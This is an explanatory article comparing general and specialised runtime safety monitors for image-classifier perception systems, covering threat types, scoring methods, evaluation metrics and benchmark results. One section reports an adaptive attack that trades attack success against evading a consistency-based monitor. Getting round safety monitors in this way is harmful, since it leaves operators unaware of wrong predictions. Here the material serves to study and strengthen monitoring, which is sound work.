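# One general safety monitor or several specialised ones for detecting threats to machine-learning systems

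## What a runtime monitor does and which threats it should catch

A runtime monitor checks a machine-learning model while it is in use and raises an alarm when a prediction looks unreliable. Engineers attach such monitors mostly to perception systems, such as the neural networks that find pedestrians in a car's camera image or a runway in the view from a cockpit. Testing before deployment cannot cover every scene a network will meet, and the network's own confidence is a poor guide because it can be high for a wrong answer. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that work alongside a network without changing it. Some check the network's input, others its internal values or its output.

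The designers of a runtime monitor have to decide how many kinds of threat it should catch. A general monitor has one score and one threshold and is meant to catch every kind. A specialised monitor has a design, a training set or a threshold suited to one kind. Most of the evidence on the choice between them comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

### From image to alarm

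Take a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog, ship and truck. A photograph of a truck enters as a grid of pixel values. The network's layers turn these values into features, and the last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z into positive shares that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_10)]

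The class with the largest share becomes the prediction. The oldest and simplest monitor, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, treats a low value of that share as a warning. Suppose there are only three classes, truck, plane and ship, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. The share for truck is then 0.87. The monitor subtracts this from one to get a score of 0.13, and a higher score is more alarming. If the engineers have set the threshold at 0.3, the monitor accepts the prediction. Now suppose that blurring the photograph changes the logits to 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The prediction is still "truck", but its share drops to 0.55 and the score rises to 0.45. The monitor raises an alarm and rejects the prediction, even though "truck" is correct.

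A monitor computes a score s(x) for an input x and rejects the prediction if s(x) is above a threshold τ. Monitors differ in the score they use, such as the distance between the image's features and those of the training images. Some works reverse the scale. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), for example, gives high scores to normal inputs and rejects those that score below τ. The direction of the scale makes no substantive difference, but overlooking it makes a results table easy to misread.

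A false alarm can cause harm as well as annoyance, because the response to a rejection can itself be dangerous. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual responses, which include switching to a simpler controller, returning control to the human driver, and emergency braking. It adds that a handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that braking hard may be unsafe on a motorway.

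### The threats

The same survey sorts the inputs that lead a perception model into error. Its first category is in-distribution errors, which are mistakes on inputs from the same source as the training data. The best classifier that Ferreira and colleagues cite for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, was right on close to 91% of test images. It was therefore wrong on roughly one ordinary photograph in eleven, without fog, an attacker or a strange object causing the error.

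Novelty means that the input's true class is not one the model covers. The survey's example is a network trained to label street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, which has no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every label the network can give the dog's pixels is wrong.

In a covariate shift, the classes are familiar but the conditions have changed, such as when there is snow, fog or darkness, or when a failing camera adds noise to the image. In a semantic shift, the classes are also familiar, but the objects have unusual attributes or stand in unusual relations to their surroundings. For example, a pedestrian detector trained in summer may have to detect people in winter coats, or a truck may be lying on its side.

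The last category is adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model err, usually with high confidence. For example, an attacker might paint black lines on a road so that a car's model mistakes them for lane markings.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Noise-removal software or a backup sensor may restore a correct prediction after a covariate shift, but neither will help with the overturned truck. After a novelty alarm, asking the model for a better answer is pointless because the right answer is not among those it can give. Ferreira and colleagues hold that adversarial examples call for specialised monitors because such inputs are likely to defeat generic ones. This supports the specialised design, but they offer it as a judgement, not a measured result.

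The terminology is not settled. Yang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, which Ferreira and colleagues call novelty. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also uses "semantic shift" this way, and counts adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), uses the term for both new classes and new attributes of known classes, and places adversarial attacks among the errors on in-distribution data. A monitor said to detect semantic shift may therefore detect a new class, such as dogs on the road, or a new attribute of a known class, such as coats on pedestrians. The narrower sense is more useful for choosing monitors, because a model can still recognise pedestrians when they wear coats.

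### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should detect unusual inputs or wrong predictions. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same source as the training data, and an OOD monitor should reject exactly those inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the model's prediction on it is wrong, whatever the cause.

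Their definitions are short. Let f(x) be the model's prediction and Ω(x) the true answer. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input inside D_f and rejects every input outside it. A perfect OOD monitor does the same for D_ID, the set of everything from the training source. Only D_f depends on the model f, so if engineers replace the network, the inputs that an OMS monitor should reject will probably change, while those that an OOD monitor should reject will not.

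Guérin and colleagues use brightened CIFAR-10 photographs to show how the two targets differ. Their network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It still correctly labelled one photograph of a cat at factor 4, so an OMS monitor should accept that image even though an OOD monitor should reject it. The network misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog, which an OOD monitor should accept but an OMS monitor should reject. Novelty is a partial exception because no prediction on a novel input can be right, so a monitor that rejects one is correct by either standard.

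The case for OMS rests partly on the vagueness of the alternative, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. At brightness factor 2, for example, the network still gets four in five images right, so it is unclear whether those images should count as OOD. Whoever assembles the test has to choose where to draw the line. Whether a prediction was wrong is much less open to choice, at least where labels exist. Guérin and colleagues also report experiments in which good OOD results were a misleading guide to error detection.

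Dario and colleagues still see a separate role for OOD monitors as a precaution, because it may be wise to reject a prediction, even a correct one, when the training data did not prepare the network for the input. The washed-out cat gives this view some support, since few engineers would want to rely on a network that is right 38% of the time. Yang and colleagues observe that finding new classes is also useful to people who collect data and extend a model over time. But a monitor meant to stop bad predictions needs the OMS standard, because a perfect OOD monitor would accept every in-distribution error. The OMS standard also makes the general monitor coherent, since it gives it a single target for all five threats.

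### Counting hits and false alarms

The basic measures come from a table of counts. Imagine 1,000 images, of which the classifier gets 100 wrong, and a monitor with a fixed threshold:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Prediction right | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of inputs the monitor should reject that it does reject, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs it should accept that it rejects instead, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Under the OOD standard, the rows would be labelled "out-of-distribution" and "in-distribution", and the same alarms would give different rates.

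Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, 45 of the 125 alarms in the table are false. If the classifier made only 10 errors per 1,000 images and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 8 justified alarms and 50 false ones.

Both rates depend on the threshold, since a stricter one catches more errors but also rejects more good predictions. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen good one. If two bad inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the bad input scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

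The AUROC does not provide a threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high value suggests a good threshold exists but does not ensure that anyone can easily find it. A deployed monitor needs a specific threshold, which engineers have to choose before they know which threats will turn up.

### Four designs that are easy to confuse

The choice between one monitor and several covers at least four designs. The simplest is one score with one threshold, like the general monitor in the truck example. It treats every input the same way, whatever may be wrong with it.

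A second possibility is to keep the one score and give it a separate threshold for each threat. Dang and colleagues tested a version of this. They took each monitor's score as given and, in two of their four tuning schemes, used examples of the threat they would then test to help set the threshold. Such a monitor counts as specialised, although only its threshold is specific to the threat. Separate thresholds make a difference only if the engineers have another way of knowing which threat is present. Otherwise, all the thresholds apply to every input, and only the lowest has any effect. If fog calls for a threshold of 0.3 and novelty for 0.2, for example, any score above 0.2 sets off the alarm.

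A monitor can also combine several general scores into one. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a single scoring function that combines existing OOD detectors, none of which is assigned to a specific threat. It argues that the combination is more robust across different types of OOD input.

Finally, some systems use separate specialised monitors. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a traffic-sign system with monitors for weaknesses in robustness, interpretability and uncertainty. Another model uses their outputs to make the decision. Dario and colleagues built a simpler system for finding runways in images. Its first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the ranges in the training data. The third compares values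 from the network's last layer with those that accompanied correct detections. The system rejects an image if any monitor flags it, which is known as the OR rule.

The network erred on about 20% of their 2,212 ordinary test images. Each monitor alone caught between 20% and 23% of these errors, and all three together caught 48%, according to detection rates recalculated from their figures. The separate rates add up to 63%, so the monitors evidently catch largely different errors, with some overlap. The three together also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly, compared with 8% for the last-layer monitor alone. Dario and colleagues did not test whether a single monitor strict enough to reject 39% of the good images would have caught just as many errors.

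The last two designs are both called monitor ensembles because they merge the scores or alarms of several monitors into one decision. The shared name makes it easy to mistake evidence for one design as evidence for the other. If a blend of general scores beats each of its members, that supports blending, but it is not evidence that separate monitors built for fog and for attacks would do even better.

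Expert opinion does not settle whether one general monitor is better than several specialised ones. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor can deal with all the risks, but they base this on a review of what published methods address, not on a head-to-head test. Ferreira and colleagues insist on special treatment for adversarial inputs, yet note that many detection mechanisms are generic enough to serve against several threats. The two designs should be compared by how many bad predictions they catch at the same false-alarm rate and with the same resources. Under the OR rule, an extra monitor can only add alarms, so it can never lower the detection rate. A comparison that ignored false alarms and resources would therefore favour the larger collection even if the extra monitors raised their alarms at random.

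## Finding which signals respond to which threat

Several specialised monitors can improve on a general one only if their scores react to different errors, because scores that always rise together would raise the same alarms. Engineers therefore need to know which measurable quantities change under each threat before they choose a design. A monitor can measure the network's input pixels, its internal values, or its output confidence.

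### Pixels, features and confidence

A common way to monitor pixels is to train a second network to compress normal images and rebuild them. That network becomes good at rebuilding images like those in its training set and tends to do worse on others. The score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

Here r(x) is the rebuilt image, and the formula adds up the squared differences between its pixels and those of the original. For example, if an image has four pixels with brightness values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the network rebuilds them as 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the error is 0.02. If a sensor fault turns the last pixel black and the network still rebuilds it as 0.7, the error rises to 0.50.

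A score that measures how much an image differs from its rebuilt copy is likely to respond to dead pixels, noise and heavy weather. It will probably miss most adversarial examples, because an attacker can often fool the classifier by changing each pixel by less than 1% of its range. It will probably also miss the classifier's ordinary mistakes, because the rebuilt copy doesn't show whether the classifier labelled the original correctly.

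Monitors of hidden-layer values usually start from the features, the list of numbers h(x) that the network passes to its last layer. One widely used score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The vector μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, which average 5 and 2 for trucks, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Images with features (7, 2) and (5, 4) both lie two units from the average. The first scores 1 and the second scores 16, because a difference of two units is unremarkable in the first feature but extreme in the second.

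In a box test, which is cruder, engineers record the smallest and largest value each feature took on training images of a class, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image falls outside those limits. If truck images gave values from 1 to 9 on one feature and from 0.5 to 3.5 on another, an image at (7, 2) passes and one at (5, 4) fails. Widening the box reduces false alarms but lets more bad inputs through.

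Feature scores miss any change that the network's layers cancel out. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a few black pixels, which are plainly abnormal in the image but barely alter the features or the output. Such a miss is often harmless, because if the features stay the same, so does the prediction, and a truck with a few black pixels is still a truck. A miss is harmful when the input's features look normal for the wrong class, such as when the network places a frog or a new kind of animal among the cats.

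Output monitors use the logits or the softmax shares. Maximum softmax probability should be good at finding ordinary mistakes, because many of them occur when two classes compete and neither gets a large share. However, an attacker can drive the share of a wrong class close to one. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards the overall strength of the evidence. For example, the top class gets a share of 0.87 whether the logits are 4, 2 and 0 or 1, −1 and −3. The energy score, −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …], distinguishes the two cases. It is about −4.1 in the first and −1.1 in the second, and a higher score is more alarming.

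These expectations follow from how the scores work. Experiments confirm some of them and complicate others.

### Confidence and consistency under attack

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the clearest case of signals that complement each other. It examines a score that measures whether a prediction stays the same under small, harmless changes to the image. The monitor makes six altered copies of each image. It rotates one by two degrees, brightens one by 10%, raises the contrast of another by 10%, and applies faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression to one each. It then runs the classifier on all of them.

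Let S be the fraction of copies that keep the original label and D the average change in the top class's confidence. The consistency score is

C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

A low value of C is a warning. If five of six copies of a truck photograph are still labelled "truck" and the confidence changes by 0.10 on average, C is 0.87.

Kalita and Singh tested this score on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using three random samples of test images per network, for 42 runs in total. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly computes how each pixel should change to push the network towards an error, takes a small step in that direction, and keeps every pixel within a fixed budget of its original value. A budget of 2/255 allows a change of two brightness levels out of 255. The attack was not designed to evade a monitor. The novel images were photographs of house numbers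 from the SVHN dataset and pictures from CIFAR-100, whose classes are more similar to those of CIFAR-10 than SVHN's are. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary test images from attacked or novel ones.

| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
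| Consistency, six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Feature drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

Feature drift, the distance that the network's features move under the same six changes, was the best detector of attacks at every budget and the worst detector of house numbers. Softmax confidence was the worst detector of attacks but close to the best on novel classes. Kalita and Singh predicted in writing before the experiment that consistency would beat confidence under attack but not on CIFAR-100, and both predictions held.

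An AUROC of 0.023 is far from chance, because it means that an attacked image almost always gets a higher confidence than a clean one. Reversing the score, so that the monitor rejects very confident predictions, would raise the AUROC under the strongest attack to 0.977 but lower it on house numbers to 0.11. Confidence carries information about both threats, but they push it in opposite directions, so no single cut-off on confidence can work for both.

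Consistency helps under attack because an attack depends on a precise pattern of small pixel changes, and smoothing the image partly removes that pattern. A label that changes after slight blurring was probably resting on it. On ordinary images the score adds almost nothing, for a reason that Kalita and Singh derive from the logits. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the vector of changes that an alteration causes in the logits. The label can flip only if

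γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

Blurring the truck photograph used earlier to explain softmax changed its logits from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The original margin was 2 and √2 · ‖Δ‖ is 3, so the predicted class could have changed, although it did not. Because the original output already contains the margin, consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones at the same margin.

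Kalita and Singh sorted ordinary images by margin into ten groups and tested whether the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. Maximum softmax probability reached 0.920 and consistency reached 0.904 for finding ordinary mistakes by the 14 CIFAR-10 networks.

Image noise is a partial exception. It makes networks overconfident, and on four kinds of noise the consistency score found errors better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. On blurred images the consistency score did worse by about 0.04. The benefit from adding consistency to confidence also shrank from 0.13 to 0.009 when the rule for combining them came from clean images alone, so an engineer who has never seen the noise can't count on that benefit.

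A larger caveat to the results under attack is that the consistency score detected attacks less well when they aimed for both a wrong label and stability under the six changes. Kalita and Singh tried this adaptive attack on four of the networks. With a budget of 4/255 and no weight on stability, it changed the prediction on 98% of images, and the consistency score detected the attacked images with an AUROC of 0.81. A moderate weight on stability reduced the success rate to 70% and the AUROC to 0.67. A heavy weight reduced the AUROC to 0.09, but then only 6% of the attacks changed the prediction.

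Kalita and Singh read this as a trade-off for the attacker, who can rarely both fool the model and remain stable. The middle setting is less reassuring, because the attacker kept most of the success while the monitor lost much of its advantage. They tried only one such objective, warn that stronger ones may break the trade-off, and do not claim adversarial robustness. Their adaptive results cover only the consistency score, so they do not show how well feature drift, the strongest detector in the table, would work against an adaptive attacker.

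### The 2021 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tried to compare pixel, feature and output monitors across many threats at once. They built 79 test datasets from CIFAR-10 and two collections of traffic signs. The datasets covered five types of threat: new classes, adversarial attacks, changed conditions such as snow or rotation, sensor noise, and severe sensor failures that left an image meaningless.

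They chose one monitor of each kind. The first reconstructed images and compared the error with a threshold. The second applied a box test to values from a hidden layer. The third was ODIN, which adjusts the input slightly and rescales the softmax probabilities before checking the confidence. Its inventors designed it to separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than plain softmax does.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which condenses a table of hits and false alarms into one number:

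MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of justified alarms, FP is the number of false alarms, TN is the number of good inputs the monitor accepted, and FN is the number of bad inputs it missed. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one no better than random alarms, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The imaginary monitor with 80 justified alarms, 45 false ones, 20 misses and 855 correct acceptances has an MCC of 0.68.

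Few of the real monitors came close to that. The best of nine results on new classes was 0.23, and results on adversarial images ranged from −0.23 to 0.19. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow, by far the best of the published weather results. On the same signs in thick fog, it scored −0.28 and was more likely to reject a normal image than a foggy one.

How well reconstruction error detected snow or fog depended on the dataset as well as the weather. It detected snow and missed fog on the traffic-sign images, but on CIFAR-10 it scored −0.01 on heavy snow and 0.47 on thick fog. A monitor chosen for snow because of the traffic-sign result would therefore have failed on CIFAR-10.

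ODIN ranked first on more datasets than the other two, but the three did not differ significantly in a statistical test of their rankings. Attaching a monitor also worsened performance on ordinary images. The traffic-sign classifier's MCC fell from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its decisions.

The thresholds explain part of this poor performance. Unlike the AUROC, the MCC depends on both a score and its threshold, and Ferreira and colleagues set all thresholds from normal data alone. For the reconstruction monitor, they used the average error on training images of each class. Many normal images have above-average error, and this monitor rejected at least half of the normal images in all three novelty tests. A score with a poor MCC may therefore have separated the images well at a better threshold. The classifier was also LeNet, a simple network with about 100,000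 parameters, whose features may be less informative than those of a modern network. The benchmark is best taken as early evidence that a monitor's success on one threat is a poor predictor of its success on another, and as a weak guide to which signal suits which threat today.

### Novel classes, ordinary mistakes and the effect of training

Larger tests on modern networks have also found no overall winner, and they help explain why. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 OOD detection methods on 56 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The versions differed only in how they were trained, for example with distorted images or adversarial examples. Eight test sets supplied unfamiliar inputs, ranging from classes close to those of ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

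Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of three methods is the most directly relevant to choosing signals. The first method was maximum softmax probability. The second, KNN, measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. The third, GRAM, compares statistics from shallow and deep layers with those of the training data. They measured how well each method's score separated right from wrong predictions on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and how well it separated ordinary pictures from unfamiliar ones.

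| Method | Right vs wrong predictions | Right predictions vs unfamiliar inputs | Wrong predictions vs unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

By these figures, GRAM is excellent at detecting unfamiliar inputs but no better than chance at finding the network's ordinary mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues count this as a strength because they want a detector that responds only to unfamiliar inputs. It is a serious gap in a monitor that should reject wrong predictions whatever their cause. For such a monitor, the low 0.68 for softmax confidence does little harm, because the pictures it confuses are misclassified or unfamiliar, and the monitor should reject both.

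The same tests show how much a result depends on the network. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of unfamiliar input and another 21% to the pairing of method and training recipe, far more than to either the method or the recipe alone. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal values before computing a confidence score, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but did markedly worse on some recipes. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and varied less. Many methods performed best on the standard ResNet-50, probably because their designers had developed them on it.

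An engineer who retrains a network may therefore have to work out again which signals to use. The study covers only one architecture in detail and did not test the detection of adversarial inputs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the architecture. Simple confidence scores were best at finding ordinary mistakes in both main designs tested, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Other scores were better at detecting novelty. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin did best when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar to it. In transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the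 main directions of variation in the training data.

They also found that these changes were partly predictable. From eight measurements of how tightly a trained network clusters its features, they could predict a shortlist of suitable detectors without any unfamiliar images. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. The test covered one new architecture, and the shortfall was calculated using the best detector on the shortlist, which an engineer would still have to identify.

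### Scores that connect the shift to the prediction

A designer of a general monitor might respond by building a score that reacts to any change that matters to the network and ignores the rest. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose one. It combines two ingredients. The first is the gradient ∇f(x), which records how the network's output f would change if each pixel changed slightly. The second, ∇log p(x), points towards images that are more typical of the training data, and a separate generative model estimates it. The score is

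L f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

where Δf measures the curvature of the output. Averaged over the training distribution, this quantity is zero. If the inputs drift in a direction to which the network is sensitive, the average moves away from zero. If they drift in a direction that the network ignores, it hardly moves.

Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network to compute x₂ − x₁ from two-dimensional points, then moved the test points a fixed distance in different directions. Raising both coordinates equally leaves the answer unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other changes it most. The score followed the prediction error in every direction. A second score, based only on how typical the points were, stayed nearly constant because all the shifts were the same size. On handwritten digits, the first score stayed near zero when the digits moved across the frame, which did not affect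 accuracy, and rose when they rotated, which did affect it.

On harder images, the ranking of methods again depended on the threat. In the CIFAR-10 tests, TASTE had the highest AUROC against adversarial images, 0.61, while maximum softmax probability scored 0.36. On standard sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score led with 0.85 and TASTE scored 0.76. The contrast was sharper on ImageNet, where ViM, which combines features and logits, scored 0.94 on unfamiliar images and 0.38 on adversarial ones. SCOPED, which relies on a generative model, scored 0.79 on adversarial images and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. An extended version of TASTE had the best overall average. It scored 0.77 on adversarial images, second to SCOPED, and 0.85 on unfamiliar images, where seven other methods scored higher.

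Kalita and Singh's tests and Kozyra and Reinert's both found that softmax confidence falls below chance under attack and that feature scores do better, but they differ on how much better. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.72 to 0.88 on attacked CIFAR-10 images in Kalita and Singh's experiment and only 0.58 in Kozyra and Reinert's, which used different networks and a different mix of attacks. The evidence that feature scores do better is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

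All ten methods had difficulty detecting changed conditions, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on CIFAR-10 images with fog, blur, noise and similar corruptions. However, the test counts every corrupted image as one to detect, even if the network still labels it correctly, so a method that ignored harmless corruption, as TASTE should, would score lower.

### Detecting a threat and naming it

Jaziri and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why one score cannot detect every threat, extending a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and φ any score that turns an input into a single number. Their proposition assumes that, over some range of scores that occurs with positive probability, different inputs can share the same score. Practically every useful score meets this condition, since many different photographs can have a confidence of 0.87. Under this condition,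 there are two other distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, which differ from P and from each other but produce exactly the same distribution of scores as P.

The proof constructs Q₁ and Q₂ by shifting probability between inputs that share a score. Suppose normal images are 25% trucks by day, 25% trucks by night, 25% ships by day and 25% ships by night. The monitor gives every truck a score of 0.1 and every ship a score of 0.3. Q₁ contains 40% trucks by day and 10% by night, Q₂ contains 10% by day and 40% by night, and the ships are unchanged in both. In all three distributions, half the scores are 0.1 and half are 0.3. The monitor therefore raises alarms equally often on all three at any threshold, so its detection rate for either shift equals its false-alarm rate.

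The argument proves that a single score cannot distinguish some shifts, but not that it merges fog and novelty or any other named pair of threats. The shifts in the proof also consist of familiar inputs in new proportions, which a monitor of individual predictions may have no reason to reject. The same construction works against ten scores if different inputs can still share all ten values, so adding scores can reduce the number of shifts that a system misses without bringing it to zero.

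The experiments in the same paper are more informative about practical threats. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Jaziri and colleagues tested five kinds of abnormal input: adversarial images, mirror images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distance separated them from normal images with an average AUROC of 0.84. A small neural network given only that distance identified the kind of input correctly just 50% of the time. Mirror and adversarial images tended to score close to normal ones, while butterflies and digits scored as more unusual, but the ranges overlapped heavily.

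The small network named the kind of input much more accurately when it had more scores to work from. Given the scores of ten ordinary detectors, it was right 71% of the time. DISC, the method that Jaziri and colleagues propose, did equally well. It adds noise to an image at several strengths, uses a generative model to remove the noise, and records how the results differ from the original, using several measures of pixel error, structure and texture. On ImageNet, DISC named the kind of input correctly 62% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten detectors together.

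Detecting a threat and naming it are separate abilities. DISC was much better at naming threats than the Mahalanobis distance, but its average AUROC for detecting them on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower, at 0.83. If a vehicle brakes at every alarm, a single score that rises for all five kinds of input is enough. Naming matters when the response depends on the cause, as it does for fog and unknown objects. To name threats, the small network needed labelled examples of every kind, and it would give a threat missing from those examples the name of one that was present.

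The case for several signals is strongest where a single score fails at detection itself, as softmax confidence does under attack and GRAM does on ordinary mistakes.

### Single inputs and windows of inputs

All the scores so far apply to one image at a time. Some threats change a single image too little for these scores to detect. For example, dust building up on a camera lens may change each frame by less than the normal difference between one street and the next, so it shows up only in the average over many frames.

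Suppose a score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal images, and the dust raises the average to 0.3. On single images, a threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 9%. If the monitor instead averages the scores over a window of 100 independent images, the standard deviation of that average is 0.1. A threshold of 0.1645 then keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% per window and raises the detection rate to 91%.

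An adversarial image is easier to detect when the monitor judges each image alone instead of averaging over a window. An image with a score of 4 is easily rejected on its own, but it adds only about 0.04 to the average of 100 images, well below the threshold. The attacker may also need only one wrong prediction, and an alarm at the end of the window would come after the system had acted on it. Averaging could likewise miss a single dog on the road or detect it too late.

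Windows have other drawbacks. At 30 frames per second, a window of 100 frames takes more than three seconds to fill. Successive video frames also resemble each other, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent images, and the gain is smaller than calculated. An alarm about a window doesn't show which of its predictions were wrong, so it is better suited to triggering maintenance or slowing the vehicle than to rejecting a particular label.

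The same score can often be used both on single inputs and on a whole test set. Kozyra and Reinert apply theirs to individual images and average it over a test set to detect an overall shift. Their mathematical guarantee concerns the average, and they warn that it does not ensure reliable detection for a single input. Kalita and Singh used confidence to estimate a network's accuracy on corrupted images without labels, based on the share of images whose confidence exceeded a set level. Their estimate was off by about five percentage points on average, compared with twelve when they used consistency instead.

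Averaging does not help if the score's distribution does not change at all, as in Jaziri and colleagues' proposition. Most published tests also do not show how well windows work on gradual change. The 2021 benchmark, for example, presented its images in random order, so it contained no slow drift to detect. A general monitor covering both dust and attacks would therefore need at least two decision rules, one for the current image and one for the recent average, even if both used the same score.

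## Testing how far one general monitor can go

Engineers who build specialised monitors have to foresee each threat, such as fog, attacks or unknown objects. They may not foresee a cracked lens or a software fault that swaps two colour channels. A general monitor that looks for wrong predictions doesn't require them to identify threats in advance, and they can check it on any labelled data.

A single general monitor is also simpler to maintain. Retraining a network usually shifts its scores, so somebody has to set the thresholds again. Five specialised monitors have five thresholds to set instead of one, and the system's overall false-alarm rate depends on all five together.

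A general score may also do better when causes of error combine. For example, light fog and a van's slightly odd shape could together mislead the classifier, even if the fog is too thin to trigger the fog monitor and the shape is not odd enough to trigger the novelty monitor. A score that tracks the classifier's uncertainty could respond to the combined effect.

A general monitor can draw on several signals, such as pixels, features and confidence, provided that it combines them into one score with one threshold. But if it is to catch threats that nobody foresaw, engineers must be able to define the score and set the threshold without examples of those threats. Several methods that look general need such examples.

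### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) made the best-known early attempt at a general monitor in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They knew of no existing detector that worked well on both threats and wanted one that engineers could add to any trained softmax classifier without retraining it.

Their score, d(x), is the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features h(x) to the nearest class mean. To compute it, they average the features of the N_c training images in each class c, then pool the deviations from all the classes into one shared covariance matrix:

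μ_c = (1/N_c) × the sum of h(x_i) over the training images of class c

Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (h(x_i) − μ_c)(h(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ over all N training images, using the mean of each image's own class

Lee and colleagues justify this score through a link with softmax. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean and the shared covariance. Up to a constant, the log-probability of class c given the features h is then

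−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

where π_c is the share of class c in the training data. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax turns these values into shares. The rest is linear in h, like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. The term that cancels, however, carries information about how far the input lies from all the classes. Softmax discards it and the distance keeps it.

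An example with one feature shows how softmax share and distance differ. Suppose ships average 0 on this feature and trucks average 4, with a standard deviation of 1 and equal numbers of each. An image with a value of 4 gets a softmax share of 0.9997 for truck and a distance of 0. An image with a value of 10 gets a share even closer to 1, but it lies six standard deviations from the truck average, so its distance is 6² = 36.

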